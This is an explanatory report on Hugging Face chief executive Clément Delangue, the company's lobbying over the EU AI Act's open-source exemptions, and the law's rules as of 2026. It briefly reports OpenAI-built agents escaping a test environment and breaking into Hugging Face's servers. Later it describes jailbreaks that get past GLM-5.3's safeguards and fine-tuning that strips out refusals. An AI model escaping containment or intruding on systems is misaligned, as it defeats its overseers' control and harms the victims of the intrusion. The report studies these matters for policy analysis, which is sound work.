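# Clément Delangue on the EU AI Act, open-source exemptions and European AI

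## Delangue, Hugging Face and the making of the AI Act

Clément Delangue is a French entrepreneur and the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs the largest online platform for sharing artificial intelligence models. Developers upload models and datasets, and other people download them, usually for free. In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, Hugging Face joined GitHub, Creative Commons and other organisations in asking for clearer rules on openly shared models. Delangue has also argued that open models give France and Europe more control over their own AI.

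### The company and its business

Delangue grew up in La Bassée, a small town in the north of France, where his father ran a lawnmower shop. After university he worked for Moodstocks, a Paris start-up whose app recognised objects through a phone camera, and there he first encountered machine learning. Eifling's *Open-Sourcing the Future of AI*, a profile of Hugging Face published by Sequoia, a venture capital firm that had invested in the company, describes how Delangue joined two other Frenchmen in New York in 2016: Julien Chaumond, an engineer who had worked in France's economics ministry, and Thomas Wolf, a physicist turned patent lawyer. They set out to build a chatbot for teenagers that could talk about anything and would be fun to use.

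Hugging Face changed direction in 2018. That October, Google released BERT, a language model that most people found hard to use and that ran only on Google's framework, TensorFlow. Within a week the Hugging Face team had a version working in PyTorch, a rival framework, and gave the code away. Researchers took it up quickly, and the founders began to publish the other tools they had made for the chatbot. This work grew into Transformers, a software library for loading and running models from many developers, and then into the platform itself. Eifling counted about 200,000 public models on the platform in 2023. By September 2026 it had more than 3 million, along with 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the post in which NVIDIA's chief executive announced the agreement to buy the company.

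Hugging Face can be considered either French or American. It is an American corporation headquartered in New York, though TIME called it "Paris-based" when it interviewed Delangue in 2023. It joined Station F, a large start-up incubator in Paris, and Delangue says that a big part of the team is French. French investors took part in several funding rounds, but TechCentral.ie's *Hugging Face, the French start-up that became AI's warehouse*, a profile by the news agency AFP, reports that the largest sums came from the United States. The last round, in 2023, raised $235 million at a valuation of $4.5 billion from investors including Google, Salesforce and Nvidia.

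Most of what people do on the platform is free. The AFP profile lists three main sources of revenue: storing data, renting out computing power to run models, and selling tools for managing AI. A company without suitable hardware might find a model in the free catalogue, test it, and then pay Hugging Face to run it. Revenue is small for a platform of this size. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn*, put the purchase price at about 86 times revenue, which implies revenue of roughly $150 million a year, or a little over $8 per user.

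The people who upload to the catalogue get no share of this. Eric Hartford, who created the open model Dolphin, complained to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji* that the company had never found a way for developers to earn money from their uploads.

This arrangement gives Hugging Face a commercial stake in the AI Act. Its paid services depend on a large supply of models that other people publish without payment from the platform, and a developer who earns nothing from a release has little reason to accept legal duties or liability for it. If fewer people published, Hugging Face would have fewer models to store and run. Rules for developers can also apply to Hugging Face directly, because it makes models of its own. It started BigScience, the research collaboration that released the large language model BLOOM in 2022, and it develops a family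 of small models called SmolLM. Delangue told Eifling that making money was not the main goal, and that may well be true. But his commercial interest and his principles favour the same policies, so it is hard to tell from outside how much each influences his position.

### Weights, and what a developer gives up by publishing them

A model of this kind consists of a fairly short program that sets the order of the calculations and a very large file of numbers, called weights. BLOOM has 176 billion weights. Training repeatedly adjusts them until the model's outputs come close to what its developers want. The file contains nearly everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples to change its behavior. Fine-tuning can teach a model Breton or contract law, but it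 can also remove the refusals that the original developer trained in.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, so they can log a customer's requests, refuse them, close the account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without going through its developer. This difference mattered in July 2026, when agents built by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face first tried to use closed American models for its defence, but their safety features blocked the requests. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on their own equipment.

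"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight", and people dispute where it begins. In software, where the term originated, an open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and pass on a program. An AI model's weights are the result of training, and someone who has only the weights cannot see the training data or repeat the process. Some developers publish weights under licences that restrict what users may do, while others use a fully permissive licence but keep the training data secret. Paul Keller of Open Future, a European digital policy think tank, wrote in *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023) that releasing weights alone does not make a model open source in any meaningful way. The dispute has legal consequences because the AI Act relieves open-source models of some duties, and somebody has to decide which models qualify.

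Once a model's weights are released, the developer has few ways to control their use. Hugging Face lets developers limit downloads to people they approve, such as researchers, and Delangue has pointed to this feature as a way of making releases safer. It works only if nobody with a copy shares it. Hugging Face can also take down a model's page, but copies already downloaded remain and can be uploaded elsewhere. A licence can forbid harmful uses, as do the Open RAIL licences that several developers adopted in 2022, but Open Future questioned whether anyone could enforce such terms, and on what legal basis.

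Both sides of the policy argument start from this loss of control. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) asked legislators not to create an expectation that open-source developers can answer for what others do with their work. On this view, developers should provide good documentation, and the duties should fall on whoever puts the model to a risky use. The argument on the other side is that nobody can recall a dangerous model, so its developer can act only before publication, which is a reason to ask more of open developers. That reason hardly matters for a small model that sorts invoices, but it matters a great deal for one that could help an amateur attack a power grid. Much of the later negotiation was about where to draw a line between such cases.

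### How the EU wrote the law

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, whose members are elected, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from the three institutions then meet privately, in what is called a trilogue, to agree on a single text. For the AI Act, this process took from April 2021 to December 2023, and the technology changed considerably during that time.

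The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI. It banned a few practices outright and put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those for law enforcement or critical infrastructure. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), who worked for Hugging Face, noted in *Deciphering Open Source in the EU AI Act* that the proposal did not mention open source. A general-purpose model, whether open or closed, fell outside the law unless somebody used it in a high-risk system. Mozilla (2022), the maker of the Firefox browser, pointed out that under this approach a business that adapted such a model to a specific purpose would take on all the responsibilities of its provider. "Provider" is the Act's term for the person or body that develops a system or model and puts it on the market.

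The Council moved in the other direction. In May 2022, during France's rotating presidency, a compromise draft brought "general purpose AI systems" into the law, even when their provider released them "as open source software" (Council of the EU, 2022). This set off the public argument over open models. In an August 2022 article for Brookings, an American think tank, Alex Engler called the change harmful because it would create legal liability for open-source general-purpose models and so undermine their development. BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out that summer, and open-source groups and companies soon took up the argument.

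It did not persuade the Council. The position ministers adopted in December 2022 would have required general-purpose systems to meet many of the high-risk requirements, in an adapted form that the Commission would work out later. It made exceptions for small and medium-sized companies, pure research, and providers who ruled out high-risk uses. An open-source developer might qualify for one of these, but there was no exception for open source itself. Parliament's legal affairs committee, by contrast, had already proposed in September 2022 to exempt open-source systems until someone charged for them or used them for a high-risk purpose.

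Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The summary of the vote in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions an exemption for AI components under open-source licences, which Members had added to support innovation and small firms, but it does not mention that the exemption excluded foundation models. Parliament used this term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and these were the models that the open-source groups were worried about.

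Keller analysed the committee version of this text in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) and doubted that the exemption covered much beyond components that do nothing on their own. He also found a contradiction that was especially important for a company like Hugging Face. According to one recital, an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law, uploading open-source components to an open repository did not count as placing them on the market, but the article on foundation models also applied to models under open-source licences. It was therefore unclear whether the duties applied to a developer who only uploaded a foundation model.

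The trilogue was already under way that summer when Hugging Face and its allies published their joint position. The negotiators' hardest question was whether to regulate the models or let their developers regulate themselves, and it stayed open almost to the end. Late in 2023, the presidency of the Council of the EU asked member states, in a note the Council published, whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models that posed no "systemic risk".

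The deal of December 2023 roughly followed that line. It adopted the Council's term for foundation models, "general-purpose AI models", and kept Parliament's idea of binding duties for them. Providers of all such models have basic duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the law initially identifies by a threshold of 10^25 calculations in training, must also test for and reduce serious risks. Open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties, but only if they fall below the threshold.

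The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of it applied only later. Osborne (2025) explained in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a guide for the Linux Foundation's European arm, that the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them followed on 2 August 2026. Osborne also quoted the final definition of a provider, which covers those who place a model on the market "for payment or free of charge", so giving a model away does not by itself exempt its developer from the law.

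### Where Delangue and his critics part

One disagreement in the debate is whether open models should carry lighter duties than closed ones. Delangue told TIME in 2023 that the biggest risk is leaving power over AI, and understanding of it, in a few hands, and that regulators cannot regulate a technology they cannot see into. On this view, openness is itself a safety measure. Some critics reply that it also gives powerful tools to people who mean harm. Keller, who supports open source, objected that an exemption from documentation duties allows an open model to be less transparent than a closed one, which undercuts the best reason for favouring it.

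The other disagreement is about whether open models bring AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to build, run and control AI without relying on foreign companies or governments. The core of the case that they do is that a European hospital or ministry that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer or the developer's government wants it to stop. Sceptics point out that the hospital still needs other things from abroad, starting with chips. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Hugging Face, which distributes them, is an American company that has agreed to sell itself to Nvidia.

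## What Delangue and Hugging Face asked of the AI Act

Delangue made his case for open models mostly in the United States and in general terms. The specific requests on the AI Act came from Hugging Face's policy staff and from the coalitions the company joined. In April 2023 Hugging Face signed a letter to members of the European Parliament, and in July it co-signed a longer position paper for the trilogue negotiators. In both documents, the signatories accepted that some open models should carry duties and set out their views on which ones.

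### Delangue's own argument

On 22 June 2023, eight days after Parliament adopted its version of the Act, Delangue testified before the House Science Committee in Washington. Much of his argument was that when a developer publishes a model and its training data, outsiders can check the model for bias and see whose copyrighted work went into it. With a closed model, which he called a black box, they depend on what the company chooses to tell them. He said openness gives nonprofits, academics and policymakers what they need to counterbalance large private companies.

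*Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) gives an example of safety research that relied on this access. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed a way to watermark a language model's output with a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise the text as machine-made. They used OPT, a model that Meta had released openly. The method changes how a model picks each word, so they would have struggled to develop it on a model that they could only query over the internet.

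Delangue also made an economic argument. He told the committee that large language models were only a small part of AI and that most companies used smaller, specialised models that cost less to run. A bank's customer chatbot, for example, does not need to discuss subjects unrelated to banking. He mentioned marble cutters who used AI to identify materials and print shops that used it to design T-shirts. Open models let firms like these build their own tools without training a model from scratch. Delangue, whose own company also seeks profit, told TIME the same year that AI companies might have good intentions but were profit-seeking by nature.

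Delangue acknowledged in writing that fully open systems "can attract malicious actors", but added that people can misuse any system and that all systems need safeguards. Hugging Face combined documentation, limits on who could download sensitive models, and community moderation. Delangue wanted documentation for every AI system, open or closed, partly because a developer who has to write down a serious risk may decide not to go ahead. At the hearing, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, recommended mandatory testing before anyone released the largest models, since nobody could take them back afterwards. Delangue replied that secrecy would slow the United States down more than China, but he did not address Matheny's worry about misuse.

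When the committee's chairman asked how Congress could avoid stifling innovation, Delangue said rules should focus on the sectors and uses where the risks were greater. He compared AI to software, saying that governments regulate how people use software in specific fields but don't regulate software in general. This is close to the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which would have regulated uses of AI and left models mostly unregulated.

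Delangue did not make that connection himself, and he said very little about the AI Act. At the hearing he clearly referred to it only once, when he said Stanford researchers had found that BLOOM was the model that complied best with it. Hugging Face's published list of policy submissions names him on two American statements from 2023, the House testimony and a Senate statement, and on none of the European submissions. When he defended open models that September on the POLITICO Tech podcast, in *The Hugging Face case for open AI*, he was discussing regulation in Washington. GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke, was more directly involved. He spoke to policymakers in Brussels about the need to exempt developers, according to GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source*. The documents Hugging Face signed are the nearest substitute for Delangue's own views on particular articles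 of the Act.

### The letter of April 2023

By March 2023, Parliament's negotiators had drafted an exemption for open source in Article 2(5e). It covered "free and open source AI components" unless a provider put them on the market or into service as part of a high-risk system, a banned one, or one with special transparency duties. Its final sentence excluded general-purpose models and placed them under a new Article 28b, which set out duties for their developers.

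Eight organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub, Wikimedia and Creative Commons, wrote to four members of the Parliament before a vote planned for 26 April. In the letter, available as Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption*, they asked for that final sentence to be deleted: "This exemption should not apply to fundamental general purpose AI models". They called much of the draft's scope well-reasoned and did not ask for changes to the other limits, so a company that sold an open-source system, or used one for a high-risk purpose, would still have had to comply.

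Their main example came from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that had trained 16 language models to study how they behave. It saved 154 copies of each at successive stages of training and released them all. Researchers can compare the copies to learn, for instance, how a model comes to reproduce passages from its training data. Article 28b would have required developers to register their models in an EU database. If every saved copy counted as a model, the project would have needed 2,464 entries, which the signatories rounded to nearly 2,500.

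They did not explain why a regulator would count every copy. The 154 copies of a model differ only in how much training they had received, and a regulator could reasonably have accepted one entry for each of the 16 models, or one for the whole set. The figure is therefore a worst-case estimate of the paperwork. It is more useful as evidence that the drafters were thinking of companies that release a few finished products and had not considered researchers who publish their intermediate work.

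Hugging Face also had a more direct interest. The signatories welcomed the exemption because it made clear to users of Hugging Face and GitHub that sharing a component openly did not count as putting it on the market. They called this clarity essential to keeping open collaboration on AI viable in the EU. The draft also listed signs that an open-source release was commercial, one of which was providing "a software platform through which the provider monetises other services". That describes Hugging Face's own business, so the passage could have made the company's releases count as commercial while leaving its users' uploads exempt. The signatories did not object to it.

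The letter did not achieve its main aim. Parliament kept the exclusion in the text it adopted in June and reworded it to cover "foundation models".

### The position paper of July 2023

Six of the eight organisations tried again with a paper once the trilogue had begun. They were Hugging Face, GitHub, EleutherAI, Creative Commons, Open Future and LAION, a German nonprofit that publishes datasets and models. Hugging Face's blog post introducing the paper, *AI Policy @🤗*, described the Act as ground-breaking. Peter Cihon of GitHub told VentureBeat that policymakers had been thinking mainly of models that companies run on their own servers and customers access over the internet. He said rules that made sense for such companies could end up applying to hobbyists, nonprofits and students.

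The paper, *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, contains five requests:

1. Define "AI component". Parliament had based its exemption on this term without saying what it included.
2. State clearly that developing open-source components together, and putting them in public repositories, does not bring developers under the Act.
3. Set up the AI Office that Parliament had proposed to coordinate national regulators, and give open-source developers a part in its work.
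4. Allow limited testing in real-world conditions under the exemption for research.
5. Make the duties for foundation models proportionate, with different treatment for different uses and ways of developing them.

The fourth request concerned Article 2(5d), which exempted research and development but not "testing in real world conditions". Developers often put a new model on a web page for anyone to try, and Hugging Face hosted about 50,000 such demonstrations at the time. People without technical training can use them to find faults that the developers missed. The signatories understood that Parliament wanted to close a loophole, and they suggested borrowing from the Council's text, which exempted systems built for scientific research. They did not say how limited the testing should be, which is the difficult part, since OpenAI had launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview" and it soon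 had many millions of users.

The paper also gives an example of public scrutiny. Lensa, an app that turned people's photos into flattering illustrations, tended to produce sexualised pictures of women. It ran on Stable Diffusion, an image model trained on LAION's public dataset. A journalist searched that dataset and found specific images that encouraged the behaviour. The signatories pointed out that closed systems have similar biases, but outsiders cannot trace their source. The journalist needed the training data, though, because the weights alone would not have shown her where the problem came from.

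#### The objections to Article 28b

The signatories thought the biggest obstacle was the requirement for a quality management system, which consists of procedures for keeping a product up to a standard and people to run them. A volunteer project often has no final product in mind on which to base the standard, and it usually cannot pay for staff who know both the law and the technology. The signatories also worried about the duty to keep documentation for ten years, because a loose group of volunteers may have nobody to do it. EleutherAI, for example, worked for almost three years before it became a legal entity.

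These difficulties are real, but they come more from a lack of money and formal organisation than from openness. Meta, which also released open models, could easily have kept its records for ten years. An exemption for small or non-commercial developers would have solved much of the problem, whether or not they released their weights. Record-keeping was even simpler to solve, because a platform such as Hugging Face could store the files.

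The draft also called for independent experts to help assess a model's risks. The signatories feared that regulators would read this as a requirement to hire outside auditors, which would be expensive and, for many models, unnecessary. They argued that auditors already have better access to open models than to closed ones, because anyone can examine an open model. This access does not guarantee an audit, however. Hugging Face hosted more than 250,000 models in 2023, and independent experts had probably looked closely at no more than a small share of them.

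They objected to logging energy use, arguing that open projects usually train on other people's computers and that only the owner can measure the consumption accurately. But the BigScience researchers, who were part of the coalition, trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and still published the training's carbon emissions. Delangue had praised them for it at the House hearing a month earlier and said that governments should encourage more of this. A less well-connected project might get less help from the owner of its computers, which would be a reason to make the owner share the duty.

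#### Two levels of duties

Despite these objections, the coalition proposed baseline duties for all foundation models on the market or in service, rather than a blanket exemption. These duties covered risk assessment, data governance, technical documentation and transparency. They included the draft's rules on disclosing copyrighted training material, but not the registration duty behind the April example. Heavier duties, such as quality management, energy logging and ten years of record-keeping, would apply only to models that developers deployed commercially or that passed a threshold the AI Office would set and periodically review.

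Hugging Face's staff took the same position. Yacine Jernite, who led its work on machine learning and society, told VentureBeat that openness should not exempt a model from requirements, but that the requirements should not make open development impossible. Muñoz Ferrandis thought that a quality management system might be expensive for research labs and small firms, but that documentation of models and datasets was "much needed". This goes further than Delangue's comparison with software. The coalition's reason was that source code is usually enough to understand what ordinary software does, while understanding an AI system also requires knowing how its developers trained it. A hospital or bank that uses a model cannot supply that information, so the law has to require it from the developer, which means regulating more than the final use.

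The proposal has two weak points. The minor one is an inconsistency, since the signatories accepted the risk assessment clause for all models, but that clause mentions the independent experts they objected to. The more important one is close to the contradiction that Keller found in Parliament's text. The baseline duties would apply only to models on the market or in service, but the coalition also wanted uploads to public repositories to count as neither. On a literal reading, a developer who only uploaded a foundation model, as many open developers do, would have no duties, not even documentation. The signatories probably did not intend this, because they describe good documentation as necessary for any successful open project.

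### How BLOOM scored against the draft

Delangue's claim that BLOOM was the most compliant model came from *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University. They found 22 requirements for foundation models in Parliament's text and picked the 12 that they could judge from public information. They then scored ten developers, each on its best-known model, from 0 to 4 on every requirement, for a maximum of 48. Two of the researchers scored everything separately and agreed fairly well (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The whole team settled the differences.

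No model came near full marks. Tech Brew (2023) and Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023) reported these scores:

| Model | Developer | Release | Score out of 48 | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience / Hugging Face | Open | 36 | 75 |
| PaLM 2 | Google | Closed | 27 | 56 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Closed | 25 | 52 |
| LLaMA | Meta | Open | 21 | 44 |
| Claude | Anthropic | Closed | 7 | 15 |
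| Luminous | Aleph Alpha | Closed | 5 | 10 |

Delangue was right that BLOOM came first, although in his written testimony he put its score "above 75%" when it was exactly 75%. The scores don't show that open models comply better in general, since LLaMA, which Meta had released to researchers, did worse than two closed models. BLOOM's high score probably owes more to BigScience's unusually careful documentation than to the release of the weights.

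Bommasani and colleagues found that open developers did well on disclosing data and computing resources, where EleutherAI got 19 out of 20 points. Those points covered five requirements, including one on energy use, so EleutherAI must have scored at least 3 out of 4 on energy, which further weakens the coalition's objection to that duty. Closed developers did better on deployment, where their control over access helps, and PaLM 2 got 11 out of 12. Delangue mentioned EleutherAI's result in his written testimony but left out the deployment scores.

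The exercise cannot settle the argument over Article 28b, because it left out most of the duties in dispute. Greenberg's *Are AI Models Ready to Comply with the EU AI Act?* describes the 12 requirements, which include neither quality management nor ten years of record-keeping. Bommasani and colleagues said that they had omitted a few of the most substantive requirements, so that their scores made compliance look easier than it was. BLOOM therefore did well mostly on the kinds of duty the coalition was willing to accept. Two of the eight people the researchers thanked for feedback, Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face and Cihon of GitHub, worked for members of the coalition.

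Their conclusions partly supported both sides. They thought developers could meet the 12 requirements with plausible changes, since a developer that matched the better of OpenAI and BigScience on each one would score 42. They also suggested that a further duty, to report how people use a model, might apply only to the most influential developers, which is broadly similar to the coalition's two levels.

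### The dispute of November 2023

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. Neither Delangue nor Hugging Face appears to have taken a side in public. The company's list of formal submissions has nothing on the question. Its entries for that month are a statement to the US Senate, a response to the US Copyright Office and evidence to the British House of Lords. The list does not rule out private conversations with the three governments.

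The July paper gives some indication of the company's position. Its signatories shared the three governments' concern about burdens on smaller developers, but they had accepted binding duties for foundation models on the market, which self-regulation would have removed. The December deal kept binding duties, so on this point it was closer to the signatories' position than to the three governments'.

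## What the open-source exemptions cover and whether they are justified

The final Act has separate open-source exemptions for AI systems, meaning the finished tools that people use, and for the general-purpose models on which many of those tools run. Each exemption has its own conditions, so a developer who publishes both a model and a chatbot built on it has to check both sets.

### The rules for systems and for models

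Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act unless they are high-risk, banned by Article 5, or subject to the transparency duties in Article 50. Those duties require chatbots to disclose that they are machines and image generators to mark their output as artificial. An open-source program that sorts invoices is therefore exempt, but one that ranks job applicants is not, because it is high-risk. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited". Low-risk systems have very few duties anyway, so the exemption changes little for most developers.

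The rule for models matters more to Hugging Face and its users. The European Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from the first two duties, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. A separate rule exempts open-source providers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative inside it.

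To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The developer must also publish the weights, a description of the architecture, and information on how to use the model. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can dispute that presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

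| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk testing and reduction, incident reports, security | No | No | Yes |

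The exemption is based on the idea that publishing a model already makes it transparent. An open licence reveals little about the training data or compliance with copyright law, so the duties on those two subjects remain. Publication also doesn't fully replace the technical documentation, which has to describe how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. A developer can qualify for the exemption without publishing any of that. Outsiders can run their own tests on the weights, but they cannot work out from the weights what the developer knew before release.

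### How the Commission reads the conditions

The European Commission (2025) published its interpretation in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* two weeks before the duties began. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they describe how the Commission intends to enforce the law.

The guidelines settle the question about uploads that Keller raised in 2023, mostly against developers. Uploading a model to a public repository for the first time counts as placing it on the EU market. The provider is the developer who uploads the model, not the company that runs the repository, so Hugging Face does not take on a provider's duties for the millions of models that other people store with it. However, the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", so hobbyists and academic groups can argue that the rules do not apply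 to them. The guidelines do not specify where commercial activity begins.

A model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence for companies with many users. It also does not qualify if its provider charges for it, even if only businesses have to pay. A company can sell optional support or a premium version and keep the exemption, as long as the free model works without them. This is more favourable to companies like Hugging Face than Parliament's draft was.

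Developers who use Hugging Face's controls on downloads could fail one of the exemption's conditions. The European Commission accepts identity checks on users, but it treats collecting personal data as a form of payment unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. A developer who required email addresses for access and then used them for marketing would lose the exemption.

Under the guidelines, a person who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the new provider has to document only the modification. Very little fine-tuning takes close to a third, so nearly everyone who adapts an open model avoids a provider's duties.

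### Two worked examples

BLOOM shows how the thresholds work. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter, or weight, and each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and its developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens:

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23

BLOOM's training compute is above the 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model, but about a twenty-sixth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Someone modifying BLOOM would need to train it on about 122 billion more tokens to exceed the one-third threshold. When a consortium builds a model, the Commission usually considers the coordinator to be the provider, so BLOOM's provider would probably be Hugging Face. Since BLOOM came out before August 2025, its provider has until August 2027 to comply.

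BLOOM's licence would determine whether the model counted as open source if it were released today. BigScience allowed free copying and modification but prohibited some uses, including giving medical advice, predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it. One paragraph of the guidelines says a licence should contain no restrictions on use except those on attribution and on redistributing the model under similar terms. A later paragraph allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

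BigScience could probably rely on the later paragraph to justify BLOOM's ban on predicting crimes. The ban on medical advice is harder to defend, because it applies equally to a careless website and to a hospital where a doctor checks every answer. A regulator could find that disproportionate. This would change little for BLOOM, since BigScience documented the model unusually well. But a less careful developer who copied the licence could have to give regulators a technical file it had never prepared.

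Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, exceeds the threshold. Meta trained its 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the limit. Meta therefore has all the duties in the table, even though anyone can download the weights. Even below the threshold, the model would not qualify for the exemption, because its licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission from Meta.

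### What became of the 2023 requests

The final law partly meets the coalition's five requests. The Act explains "AI component" in a recital, and the AI Office exists. The research exemption covers models built solely for science, much as the coalition suggested, but excludes testing in real-world conditions. The request to keep public repositories outside the Act largely failed, because the Commission treats an upload as placing a model on the market.

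The result on proportionate duties is more surprising, because the documentation rule is looser than Hugging Face and its allies had asked for. Their coalition had offered to accept technical documentation for all foundation models on the market, but the law lifted that duty from most open ones. The ordinary duties for general-purpose models do not include quality management or ten years of record-keeping, both of which the coalition had opposed. The heavier tier of duties depends on computing and capability, and commercial use does not trigger it.

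Much of the remaining detail went into the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show compliance. Hugging Face's policy staff commented on its drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They liked much of what the first draft said about transparency but worried that its section on systemic risk would be hard on smaller developers. They wanted more attention to large-scale harms that were already happening, and argued that outsiders could help manage risks if developers disclosed enough about how they had designed and deployed their models. The company had taken a similar position in 2023.

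### The rules in December 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the law firm Cooley, the omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the exemption for open-source systems still has the same three exceptions. The omnibus postponed most duties for high-risk systems, in many cases to December 2027, which also gives open-source developers of such systems more time.

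The AI Act also kept a smaller exemption for suppliers of open-source tools and components. A company that makes a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and help they will provide. Suppliers that publish their tools and components under open-source licences do not need one, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

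The change most likely to affect open developers is a new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It covers systems made for this purpose, as well as systems where such output is foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Because the ban is in Article 5, an open-source licence gives no protection from it. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists possible precautions, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests. Someone running an open model on their own computer can switch off a filter, so its developer has to rely more on the first two. If users get around the safeguards, the provider's response need only be reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital gives "open-source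 releases" as an example.

Since August, the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, order a provider to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The office's capacity is modest, with 36 people in the evaluation unit, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

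### The safety objection

The safety objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them or enforce their safeguards. In 2023 this was mostly a worry about future models, but by 2026 there was evidence from models already in use. SaferAI, a nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to defend itself in July, on offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

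Its successor, GLM-5.3, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against protected versions of Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with open models. Still, the comparison probably understates the difference, because someone who has GLM-5.3's weights can also train the model not to refuse.

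Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones in cybersecurity. On its index, which combines several tests, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That puts open models six to seven months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

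*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI and Epoch used different tests, so Epoch's longer estimate does not mean the gap has widened again.

A gap of this size delays the danger but doesn't remove it. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model able to build such attacks, and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, with the release of GLM-5.3, broadly similar abilities became available to everyone. The delay helps only to the extent that people fix their software in time.

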